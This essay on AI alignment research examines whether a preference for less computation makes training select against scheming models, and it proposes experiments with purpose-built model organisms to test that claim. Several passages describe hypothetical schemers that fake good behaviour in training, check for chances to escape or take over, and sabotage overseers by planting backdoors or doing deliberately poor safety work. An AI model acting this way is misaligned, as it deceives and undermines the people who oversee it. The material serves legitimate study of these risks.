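# Designing experiments that test speed-prior predictions about learned goals

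## What speed-prior arguments claim about learned goals

Speed-prior arguments come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. According to these arguments, training disfavours a model that reaches good behaviour through extra reasoning about its own goals, because that reasoning uses computation that a model with the right goal doesn't need. If so, ordinary training gives some protection against models that behave well only as a means to another goal. The support for this is mostly theoretical, and much of the theory concerns computer programs that can stop as soon as they have an answer. Most neural networks perform the same number of operations regardless of what they are computing, so explaining how extra reasoning could disadvantage them takes some care.

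### One behaviour, several goals

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs score well. The score depends only on behaviour, so two networks that behave alike in training score alike, even if they produce that behaviour in different ways. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a network trained to sort images into two classes that differ in both shape and colour. A shape rule and a colour rule fit the training images equally well, but Hubinger says that testing the network on the same shapes with the colours swapped always shows that it learned the colour rule. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that leads training to favour one such rule over another.

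Goals can be underdetermined in the same way. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that is rewarded for getting gold coins within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training scores it. The model might value the coins themselves, the reward, or something that nearly always goes together with coins. It might instead value paperclips over all time, and get the coins because doing well in training is a good way to gain the power to make paperclips later.

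The intended goal is the one the designers want the model to pursue for its own sake, such as coins. The paperclip model is scheming: it behaves well in training as a means to a goal beyond training. Many authors call this deceptive alignment. Mark Xu's *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps) gives a human example. A student who cares only about eating popping candy attends an etiquette school and can graduate only by demonstrating that they care about etiquette, so they show good manners in order to leave.

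Carlsmith's main worry is that a very wide range of goals would give a model reason to scheme, while the goals that lead to good training behaviour without scheming are much more specific. He does not think counting goals settles how likely scheming is, because training may favour some kinds of model over others. A preference for models that use less computation is one possible pressure against schemers.

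### Speed priors and simplicity priors

A prior is a probability distribution over possible explanations before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff proposed the classic simplicity prior in 1964. It assigns a weight to every program that would print the observed data, and each additional bit of program length halves that weight. Short programs therefore get the most weight, however long they take to run. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber objected that this prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

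Schmidhuber had already described an alternative in 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which asks which of all computable universes we are likely to inhabit. He postulated that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute, by the most efficient method of computing everything, is inversely proportional to t. In his sampling procedure for this prior, doubling the computation time halves the probability.

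*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives comparable formulas for Solomonoff's simplicity prior, Schmidhuber's speed prior and a new variant. A program that is L bits long and needs T steps has weight 2⁻ᴸ in the simplicity prior, 2⁻ᴸ/T in the new variant and, up to a constant factor, 2⁻²ᴸ/T in Schmidhuber's prior. The table applies the three formulas to an invented pair of programs that print the same data.

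| Program (invented) | Length | Steps | Simplicity prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and slow | 10 bits | 1,024 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ |
| B, longer and fast | 15 bits | 8 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻¹⁸ | 2⁻³³ |

The simplicity prior favours A by 32 to 1, and the variant favours B by 4 to 1. Schmidhuber's prior favours A by 8 to 1 because it counts each bit of length twice. Both speed priors penalise length as well as time, so which program each one favours depends on how heavily it weights length relative to time.

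Alignment writers use these terms more loosely. A speed prior is any preference, in a learning process, for solutions that use less computation, and a simplicity prior is a preference for solutions with shorter descriptions. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) treats the speed prior as a family of priors. Some measure a program's running time, either the maximum over all inputs or the average over a particular distribution of them. Others treat the solution as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and measure its size (the number of gates) or its depth (the longest path from input to output).

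These choices affect what a speed prior could do about scheming. Paul Colognese points out in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) that a penalty on maximum running time leaves a program free to scheme on easy inputs, where it has time left over, while a penalty on average running time does not. Hubinger notes that a strong enough penalty on time or depth alone selects a lookup table that stores every training case, so a usable speed prior also needs a substantial simplicity component. Circuit size already includes one, since the number of gates is a kind of description length.

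### The reasoning a schemer has to do

Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a speed prior might prevent scheming, because planning how to deceive is "one step removed" from planning how to accomplish the intended goal. Any model that does well in training has to work out how to do the task, but a schemer also has to deduce that it should do the task. If a schemer and a non-schemer are otherwise alike, the schemer uses more computation, so a process that favours less computation will favour the non-schemer. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of this literature, compares an employee who simply wants to do the job with one who does it because the boss asked, and who also thinks about how good work might lead to promotion and eventually to the boss's position.

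The speed-prior argument against schemers assumes that the models being compared are otherwise alike. If a schemer has a very simple goal, its shorter description might offset its extra computation time, so the comparison also depends on how the prior weighs description length against time.

Carlsmith divides the additional work into three kinds:

- **Deciding to play along with training.** The model has to get from "I want this later thing" to "I should do well in training", using predictions about what doing well will bring, such as whether its goal will survive.
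- **Checking for a chance to defect.** It has to notice, often enough and accurately enough, whether it could now escape or take over, and to tell real opportunities from traps that humans have set.
- **Early undermining.** It may also act against its overseers while still under their control, for instance by putting backdoors into code or doing deliberately poor work on safety research. Then it has to carry out the sabotage and avoid getting caught.

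He expects these kinds of reasoning to differ a good deal in how much computation they take. Noticing that playing along is to its advantage is plausibly easy for a capable model. Checking for a chance to defect looks harder, at least for models only somewhat better than humans, if the overseers monitor closely and keep staging false opportunities. He compares it to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to tempt people into crimes. A model risks a worse score on its current task if it checks too much, and may miss a real chance to defect if it checks too little. Early undermining takes the most computation, just as a spy would have found it harder to sabotage the Manhattan Project than to pass as a loyal employee.

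Early undermining is optional for a schemer, and it directly lowers the score where it departs from what training rewards, so a speed prior is hardly needed to explain why training would select against it. The harder case is a schemer that does exactly what the intended goal requires and differs only in the reasoning behind its behavior. Its extra goal-related reasoning is working out that it should behave as the intended goal requires, or checking whether it still should. Some of this reasoning is not unique to schemers, since a model that values reward and has no plans beyond the episode also has to work out what training rewards before it can pursue it.

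### Cost in a network that never runs faster or slower

For an ordinary program, "slower" means taking more steps before halting. *Getting up to speed* shows that the number of steps depends on the machine, so one can't speak of the fastest algorithm without specifying a model of computation. For example, recognising strings of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones takes time proportional to N log N on a one-tape Turing machine, where N is the length of the string, but time proportional to N on a two-tape machine. In a circuit, every gate operates on every input, so average running time becomes circuit size.

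Like a circuit, a standard neural network uses fixed compute, performing the same number of operations in every forward pass, whatever it is computing. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to its next output, which in a language model is a token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Training changes the network's weights but not its layers. A reader commenting on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected to Hubinger that all deep networks of the same depth have approximately the same speed. By that measure, a schemer and a model with the intended goal are equally fast if they share an architecture, so a speed prior favors neither.

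The argument survives only if cost means computation that the task could have used. There are three places to look for it.

Each layer works on the output of the one before. If the paperclip model has to conclude that it should get gold coins before it can start planning how to get them, reaching that conclusion uses up layers, and fewer remain for the plan. Width is the amount of work that one layer can do in parallel. A model that reasons about its goal in parallel with the task loses no layers, but that reasoning takes up part of each layer's width. Token positions matter when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With a fixed limit on length, a position used to reason about the goal is unavailable for the task. Without a limit, the model can write more. Total computation then goes up and the model is slower in the ordinary sense, although each forward pass still takes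 the same amount of computation.

In all of these cases, the extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if the task could have used the computation it takes up. A network with computation to spare can do the extra reasoning without performing worse on the task. The size of the disadvantage also can't be determined from the architecture alone. Colognese observes that two models with the same architecture may have different amounts of computation available at run time, for instance because one has more of its behaviour hardcoded in the weights, and that measuring this would require better tools for inspecting networks' internals.

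Carlsmith also questions whether the penalty for extra reasoning is entirely a speed penalty. The machinery for that reasoning may have to be stored in the weights, where it takes up parameters. In that case, part of the penalty is for complexity.

### Two routes from cost to selection

If the extra reasoning takes up layers that the task could use, training could respond in two ways. Carlsmith distinguishes them for both speed and simplicity.

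One argument is that scheming lowers reward. A schemer has less computation left for the task, so it does the task slightly worse and gets less reward, and gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever does better. This assumes only that training selects for reward, which is uncontroversial. But the loss of performance has to be large enough to affect training. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the degree to which training fails to penalise such small losses. He thinks that when slack is high, other influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh the effect of scheming's extra computation. He also reports Paul Christiano's suggestion that this extra computation may matter more early in training, when a model is weak and has less reasoning capacity to spare.

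The other route is a bias in the optimiser that is independent of reward. If two models earned the same reward, training would still tend towards the one that uses less computation, much as Hubinger's image classifier tends towards colour. Carlsmith cites some evidence for a bias of this sort towards simplicity, in work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that randomly initialised networks already lean towards simple functions before any training. For speed he offers only a "perhaps". It is hard to see where a bias towards speed would come from in a fixed-compute network, because the usual training objective does not penalise using one more of the layers that will run anyway.

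Hubinger has suggested to Carlsmith that the two routes are a single question, since one can hold the bias fixed and compare rewards or hold the reward fixed and compare biases. Carlsmith is not convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. The distinction matters to an experimenter because pressure through reward should fade as spare capacity grows, while an independent preference need not fade.

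### Who expects the cost to matter

Carlsmith's best guess is that a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it in training more than its simpler goal counts in its favour. He bases this partly on a rough estimate that deciding to play along takes about a thousandth of the network's computation. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and says that both effects could be too small to matter. He still puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and aware of its own training.

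Hubinger, who stated the one-step-removed argument, doubts the speed prior as a remedy more than he doubts the extra step. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he objects to his own argument that the faster model may need a longer description, that a model with memory could store its conclusion and look it up, and that the fastest way of searching for an algorithm may find a simple, deceptive one. He also worries that speed priors generalise badly. If a model learns the physics of bouncing spheres from data in which spheres mostly hit their neighbours, a speed prior will favour checking only for nearby collisions, and the model fails once the spheres mix. He is sceptical that a speed prior could solve safety problems by itself, though he thinks more bias towards speed would probably make systems safer, possibly with some loss of performance.

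The 2022 posts in favour are more hopeful. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* asks whether the prior penalises a model more for storing a fact or for working it out again. The schemer with the simplest design has to work out its strategy and what the current task rewards in every episode, while the honest model stores a usable version of the task's objective. The post argues that storing usually carries the smaller penalty because a search has to consider wrong candidates, but the author describes this as a vague intuition. The honest model's speed advantage also depends on the schemer's design, since a schemer that stores the task's objective too, and only runs a quick check for whether it has left training, is barely slower.

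In both this post and Colognese's, developers impose the speed prior. The April post proposes starting with few passes through the network per action and adding more only until performance is good enough. Colognese also considers rewarding a network for producing its answer at an earlier layer. Carlsmith tentatively believes that ordinary training already disfavours schemers, but the success of proposals like these would not show that, because they penalize computation in a way that ordinary training of a fixed-compute network does not.

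## From the argument to predictions that could fail

The speed-prior argument is hard to refute when it is stated as a tendency. If an experimenter finds that a schemer and a model with the intended goal use the same amount of computation, a defender can reply that the difference was too small to detect. Before running the experiment, the experimenter needs to split the argument into claims that could each turn out false and state the size of the predicted effect.

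### Four claims and how each could fail

Ordinary training gives this kind of protection only if four conditions hold. First, the schemer's extra goal-related reasoning must run on training inputs. Second, it must use a measurable amount of computation. Third, that computation must be scarce enough that using some of it for this reasoning makes the model worse at the task. Fourth, training must select against the reasoning strongly enough to outweigh any advantage the schemer gets from a simpler goal.

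In the table, a readout is a quantity that an experimenter measures to show how much internal computation a behaviour uses. Spare capacity is computation the task does not need.

| Claim | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the extra reasoning runs on training inputs | Blocking the reasoning inside the network changes how the schemer behaves on ordinary training inputs | The schemer behaves just as well with the reasoning blocked |
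| Cost: the reasoning uses measurable computation | A readout that detects known amounts of added reasoning is higher for the schemer than for an otherwise similar model with the intended goal | The readout is the same for both models, although it would have picked up a difference of the predicted size |
| Scarcity: the task needs that computation | The schemer does worse at the task, and the gap grows as the network gets shallower or the task gets harder | Both models do equally well, even in a network barely deep enough for the task |
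| Selection: training acts on the cost strongly enough to outweigh a simpler goal | Training turns schemers into models with the intended goal, more often when spare capacity is low, even if the schemer's goal is simpler | Training leaves schemers as they are, or produces them equally often whatever the spare capacity |

The occurrence claim can fail through caching, which means storing the conclusion of some reasoning, in the weights or in memory, so that the model need not work it out again. Carlsmith thinks a schemer could cache "do well in training" more easily than the answer to whether now is the time to escape, which it may have to check repeatedly. A cached conclusion may take up parameters much as a goal does, which would turn part of the speed penalty into a complexity penalty. He adds that once the cached conclusion drives good behaviour, gradient descent might fix it in place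 and remove the goal that produced it, leaving a model that no longer schemes. So an experimenter testing for occurrence has to specify which reasoning should run, the decision to play along or the check for a chance to defect.

A gap in task performance alone would be weak evidence for scarcity, because a schemer might do worse for reasons that have little to do with computation. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other is waiting for a payment to spend on paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the enthusiast, whose tastes and habits are tuned to bricks, though he calls the argument speculative and puts little weight on it. If something similar holds for neural networks, a schemer could do worse even when the network has more layers than it needs. Scarcity makes the more specific prediction that the gap shrinks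 as the network gets deeper.

How sharply performance on the task should drop depends on what the layers are doing. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how much each layer changes the internal state of Pythia-410m, a small language model. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made small changes of similar size. If layers worked as successive stages, with simple inputs needing fewer of them, many more tokens would have stopped changing early. From these measurements and experiments on toy networks, they conclude that most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging. A schemer that took over a few such layers would lose a little accuracy everywhere and would probably not fail outright at anything. However, these are averages over ordinary text, and a task that needs many dependent steps in a single forward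 pass might behave differently.

The selection claim can still hold without scarcity if the optimiser itself is biased towards less computation. An experimenter who finds no loss of performance has therefore ruled out only selection through reward.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith roughly estimates the extra compute that scheming takes and compares it with the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another) per input. He supposes that deciding to play along with training takes at least ten steps, and that the model starts working towards reward only after deciding. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1%, which he treats as the share of compute that the schemer diverts from the task.

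The other side of the comparison is the number of parameters that a simpler goal saves. Carlsmith starts from a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that it devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty. If it knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most

10¹² × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁶ parameters,

or 0.0001% of the model. A schemer whose own goal needed only one parameter would save at most that much by not having honesty as a goal.

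He thinks even this figure is too high. A schemer has to understand honesty anyway to fake it, so it saves only the parameters needed to turn that concept into a goal. In a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the saving is about 50 parameters, a twenty-billionth of the model.

The extra compute is 0.1% of the total, and the saving in parameters is at most 0.0001%. Carlsmith finds it strange to expect a saving a thousand times smaller to outweigh the extra compute without some further argument.

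Of the four claims, the calculation assumes occurrence, since it has the model decide afresh on every input. It estimates the cost but does not address scarcity. It also treats a share of the serial steps as the same share of total computation. Ten steps out of 10,000 use 0.1% of the operations only if the whole width of the network stops working on the task during those steps. Carlsmith mentions that a model might do some of its goal reasoning in parallel with the task, which would make the share smaller. The estimate leaves out checking for a chance to defect, which would make the share larger.

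The parameter figure is also uncertain, because the extra reasoning may need its own parameters. If it needed more than a million in Carlsmith's example, the schemer would be the more complex of the two models and would have no simplicity advantage to outweigh.

### An exchange rate nobody has measured

Comparing the two percentages directly assumes that losing 1% of its serial steps hurts a model about as much as losing 1% of its parameters. If losing the parameters hurt more than a thousand times as much, the simpler goal would have the advantage. Carlsmith notes that the two losses could be compared by how much reward a model loses for each serial step or parameter it gives up. He invites readers who know more about network architectures to supply the trade-off. Nobody has measured it for models that differ in their goals, and it may change during training, since he suspects that both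 resources are scarcer early on.

In theoretical work, the trade-off between a solution's length and its running time is set by definition. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the time that a universal search procedure needs to find a solution as 2ˡ × T, where l is the solution's compressed length in bits and T is its running time. One extra bit therefore counts as much as a doubling of running time, as it does in the variant speed prior of Filan and colleagues. At this rate, an extra 0.1% of running time counts as much as log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014, extra bits. A schemer that needed this extra time would still be favored if its goal were one bit shorter, and saving Carlsmith's 50 bits would favor it by a factor of about 2⁵⁰. The same inputs lead to the opposite conclusion from Carlsmith's because this formula compares absolute numbers of bits, while he compares percentages.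 But there is no particular reason to think that gradient descent follows the formula.

The closest thing to a measured rate supports the opposite conclusion. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models, with one part of the prediction error depending on depth and another on width. The depth part is inversely proportional to the number of layers raised to the power 1.2 (± 0.3), and the width part to the width raised to the power 0.98. If a schemer's reasoning is equivalent to having 0.1% fewer layers, the depth part rises by about 0.12%. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so making a model narrower to remove 0.0001% of its parameters raises the width part by about 0.00005%. If the two parts were initially equal, the lost depth would increase the error over 2,000 times as much as the lost width.

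This supports Carlsmith's conclusion only if a schemer resembles a shallower network and a model with a complicated goal resembles a narrower one. The formula describes how well separately trained networks of different shapes predict text, and it was not meant to predict which of two goals a single network will learn.

Another possibility is that training penalises the overall size of the weights, rather than serial steps or the number of parameters. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small already amounts to a strong preference for simple algorithms. It cites a proof by Jacot (2025) that ties the size of the weights to the number of gates in an equivalent binary circuit. If training works this way, it penalises the extra reasoning for every gate it needs, whether the gates operate in sequence or in parallel. The penalty for ten serial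 steps would then depend on how many gates each step uses.

### Counting serial steps in a real network

Carlsmith's network was hypothetical, but Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, show how to count serial steps in real networks. They wanted to know how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down in its chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer.

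They treat a network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Since many circuits of different depths compute the same function, the depth of a network is the smallest depth among all the circuits that compute what it computes:

depth(f) = minimum over circuits C for f of (maximum over paths P in C of the length of P).

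The number of gates in the circuits can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a giant lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

To measure opaque serial depth, the experimenter marks the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as the tokens a model writes, and takes the greatest depth between marked points. A standard language model writes a token after every forward pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound.

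Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies an activation function (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds up the results (2) and applies the activation function (1), which makes 4.
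- The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9, for a network that most people would describe as having three layers.

The same rules give much larger numbers for Google's Gemma 3 language models. The largest has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. Fifty-two of the layers attend only to a limited window of text and have depth 185 each. The other 10 attend to the whole text and have depth 199 each at the maximum text length. Reading in the input and producing the output adds 52, so the upper bound is 11,662. For the smallest model, with one billion parameters, the bound is 4,490. Software that automates the count gives figures about 28% higher because it misses some ways of merging operations.

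Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth cannot solve some problems that ordinary programs solve in reasonable time. One of these is planning in Markov decision processes, where each action has partly random effects. Planning tasks are therefore better than tasks that a few layers can finish for testing whether goal reasoning takes up layers the task needs.

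*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, changes the measure in three ways. It allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, replaces the polynomial limit on size with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, and sets a more specific standard for which points count as interpretable. Roughly, the model must output text at such a point, in tokens whose meanings come from its original training on human material. Ordinary later training does not disqualify a point, even if it makes the text hard to read, so the tokens that a standard language model writes still qualify. The new gates matter more here, because one of them can replace several old ones. With some further shortcuts, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model itself is unchanged.

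The choice of marked points can matter even more in other architectures. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model that revises a whole block of text in up to 48 passes. Their upper bound was 608,016 when they treated the states between passes as opaque and 23,571 when they treated them as readable.

These bounds can supply the total to compare the schemer's ten steps with, but none of them can serve as a readout, because they are the same for any two models that share an architecture.

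### From 0.09% to 16% of the same model

Redoing Carlsmith's estimate for Gemma 3 requires deciding what counts as one of his steps. The table shows what share of each model ten steps would take up, first if a step is one elementary operation and then if it is a whole layer. The layer counts and bounds come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Ten operations | Ten layers |
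|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 0.22% | 38% |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 0.16% | 29% |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 0.11% | 21% |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 0.09% | 16% |

If each step of reasoning is one elementary operation, ten steps take up close to Carlsmith's 0.1% of the 27B model, or only about a twentieth of one layer. If each step needs a layer to itself, the same ten steps take up 16% of the network, almost 190 times as much.

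The low figure is implausible as an account of reasoning. In the 27B model, multiplying the internal state by a single weight matrix takes 14 elementary operations in sequence, one for the multiplications and 13 for adding up the results. Ten operations are too few for even one such matrix multiplication, let alone for the inference from "I want this later thing" to "I should do well in training". If each step of reasoning took one matrix multiplication, ten steps would take 140 operations, or 1.2% of the bound.

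We also can't safely assume that each step of reasoning takes a whole layer. A layer can do several things at once, and a cached conclusion might need almost no work on a given input. Training can also compress reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues mention earlier work that teaches models to do in one forward pass, without adding layers, reasoning that had taken several written steps.

But ten steps may be too few. Sheffield and colleagues include "strategically perform well in training in order to gain power later" among the tasks that seem to need a lot of serial reasoning, though they don't say how many steps it takes. If they are right, some of a schemer's reasoning might not fit into one forward pass, and the model would have to write it out in its chain of thought. Carlsmith, however, expects a capable model to find the decision to play along fairly easy. The predicted effect could depend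 as much on which view is right as on the choice of unit.

The total depth is also uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds, so the true depth may be lower and ten operations a larger share of it. Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula for standard language models gives the 27B model a depth of about 5,300, which makes ten operations 0.19% of the total. They also describe a misleading count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model that runs a long series of normalisation operations twice in each of its 61 layers, adding 12,200 to its depth. Each series handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it gives the model no useful room to reason. The added depth would make ten operations look like a smaller share of the total, even though the model can't use that depth for the task either.

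Layers are a cruder unit, but they have practical advantages. Sheffield and colleagues find that their measure correlates strongly with the number of layers across open models, and an experimenter can add layers, remove them, or read a network's state between them. The experimenter would then need to calibrate how many layers a step of reasoning takes, using reasoning of known length.

The choice of unit also determines how large a loss of performance to expect. For example, if the formula of Liu and colleagues holds for a 62-layer model, and the layers used for goal reasoning are unavailable to the task, losing ten layers would raise the depth part of the prediction error by about 23% (17% to 30%, given the uncertainty in the exponent). Losing 0.09% of the depth would raise it by about 0.1%. A modest experiment might detect the larger effect, but detecting the smaller one could require an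 impractical number of training runs.

If the experimenter doesn't choose the unit before seeing the results, the speed-prior argument is compatible with almost any result. A large difference fits if each step takes a layer, and no visible difference fits if each step takes a few operations. So the experimenter has to fix the unit in advance, along with the number of steps, the difference they should make to the readout and to task performance, and the smallest difference that would count as support.

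## Building models that act alike for different reasons

After settling the size of the predicted effect, an experimenter needs models to measure it in. Ordinary trained models are unsuitable because nobody knows whether they pursue the intended goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. Researchers instead build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a trait they want to study. Here the trait is a reason for acting, so the experimenter needs models that do the same things for different reasons.

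### What has to match

The models must give the same outputs on the inputs used for measurement. If two models head for different places, a difference in their internal computation could be due to the routes alone, because working out a winding route may take more layers than moving straight ahead.

How often the models show the behaviour also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small language models to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They wanted to know whether the method affects how easily researchers can find the quirk inside the network. A stronger quirk might be easier to find whatever the method, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until almost all versions showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's.

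A shared architecture rules out the number and width of the layers as explanations for differences between the models. Training the models on equal amounts of data rules out practice, since a network that has trained for longer may do the same task more efficiently. But a model with a harder task needs more training to do it equally well, so matching the data can make it harder to match the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used different amounts of data to get equal behaviour. In a toy world, where episodes take little compute, the experimenter can train every model for as long as the slowest learner needs. The faster learners then get extra practice after mastering the task, so it helps to measure all the models at several points in training.

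### A coin, a gem and a chain of arrows

In an invented example, a 12-layer transformer moves through a grid world one square at a time. Each grid contains a coin, an exit in the opposite direction, and a cue made of arrows. The arrows lead from a marked square to either a green or a red tile.

Model A's goal is to get the coin, and Model B's goal is to get a gem. In the 80% of episodes where the arrows lead to green, B receives the gem later if it takes the coin now, so both models go straight for the coin. In the other 20%, the coin brings no gem, so B leaves it and walks to the exit, while A still takes it. The experimenter measures the models only in the episodes where the arrows lead to green.

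B has to follow the arrows in those episodes too, because it can't tell whether the link holds until it does. Without the other 20%, it wouldn't need to check.

If the coin is the intended goal, B stands in for a schemer because it does what the intended goal requires as a means to another goal, and it has to check whether doing so still serves that other goal. Unlike a schemer, B deceives nobody, and its goal does not extend beyond training.

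### Why the link has to fail sometimes

If coins always led to gems, B could learn this once, store "get the coin" in its weights, and from then on compute no more than A does. Hubinger raises this caching objection in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, writing that the speed penalty then "reduces to the difficulty of that lookup".

The failures prevent this kind of caching. Whether the coin is worth taking varies between episodes, so the fixed weights can hold the procedure for finding the answer but not the answer itself. B could still cache the answer within an episode by following the arrows before its first move and remembering the colour. To prevent this, the experimenter shows the network the whole current grid at every step and no record of earlier steps. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used fully visible grids in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness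 in Language Model Agents*, partly to keep memory from confounding their results.

This answers only part of Hubinger's objection. B can still store the rule "if green, take the coin; if red, leave", so it only has to work out the colour each time. The design therefore measures something like Carlsmith's check for a chance to defect. It provides little evidence about the decision to play along with training, which he expects to be easier to cache.

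Model C shows the effect of caching. Its goal is the gem, like B's, and it sees the same grids, but for C the coin always brings the gem, whatever the colour of the tile, so it can learn to ignore the arrows. Model D's goal is the coin, like A's, but it has to follow the arrows for a reason unrelated to that goal. When they lead to red, it must give a signal before it goes for the coin.

| Model (invented) | Goal | Arrows lead to green (80%, measured) | Arrows lead to red (20%, not measured) | Must follow the arrows? |
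|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | No |
| B | Gem | Takes the coin | Walks to the exit | Yes |
| C | Gem | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | No |
| D | Coin | Takes the coin | Signals, then takes the coin | Yes |

A and C behave identically in all of these episodes, so the episodes would not teach C to prefer the gem. All four models therefore go through an earlier stage of training, in which the grid contains a coin and a gem and the model can take only one. The experimenter rewards A and D for taking the coin, and B and C for taking the gem. C's preference for the gem could fade during the main stage, when it no longer affects C's behavior, so the experimenter has to test for it again at the end.

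Three comparisons matter, each using the same readout on the same episodes.

- **B minus A** is the full difference between pursuing the coin as a means and pursuing it for its own sake. It includes following the arrows, but also anything else that comes with having the gem as a goal.
- **B minus C** isolates the check that B has to repeat in every episode, because both models want the gem and only B needs to find out whether the link holds.
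- **B minus D** isolates whatever is special about reasoning that concerns a goal, because both models run an equally deep check and only B's bears on what it wants.

The first comparison splits into two parts:

B − A = (B − C) + (C − A).

The last term is the extra computation that remains once a model has cached its conclusion. If Hubinger's objection is right, this term should be close to zero.

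A speed prior penalises computation regardless of what it is about, so the argument predicts a clear difference in computation between B and A and almost none between B and D. If B used much more computation than D, the experimenter would have to look for another cause, such as an extra step in B to get from the tile's colour to the coin's value.

### Four ways to build such models

The running example uses networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The experimenter sets the reward, can compute the best route in any grid, and knows that the network has learned only from this training.

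Reinforcement learning makes it hard to match the networks' training data, because each network generates its own experience. B walks to the exit in a fifth of its episodes, so it sees grids that A never sees. Its reward also arrives later, which makes it harder to learn from. The experimenter could instead compute the right moves for each goal and train the networks to imitate them on a shared set of grids. This matches the data better but gives more reason to suspect that the networks have learned moves without learning a goal.

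Toy networks are also very unlike the systems people worry about. A network trained only on grids has no concept of training or an overseer. Experiments on it can show whether a repeated check uses measurable computation, but not how much reasoning a real schemer would need.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, starts from a language model that already has such concepts. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a well-known early case, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether such a model is strategically deceptive or merely has a conditioned reflex. A reflex would need hardly any reasoning about goals, so comparing a sleeper agent with a harmless model might reveal only the computation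 used to recognise a trigger.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the system that rates outputs during training. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with hidden behaviours, four teams investigated this model without knowing its objective, and three found it. A model with an objective is closer to B than a model with a trigger is.

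Some later model organisms also reason about what they are hiding. The 13 built for *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, discuss their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it when asked. They are useful for testing lie detectors, but computation within a forward pass is harder to measure in them because they do much of the relevant reasoning in text.

The easiest method is to put the goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues did this by telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, to reach a goal square. Two prompted models can have identical weights, which removes any difference due to training. But their prompts differ, and reading a longer or more complicated prompt takes extra computation. Prompted behaviour is also harder to confine to its intended context. Szablewski and colleagues found that models with a prompted quirk showed it outside that context up to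 12.5% of the time, compared with at most 1% for their trained models.

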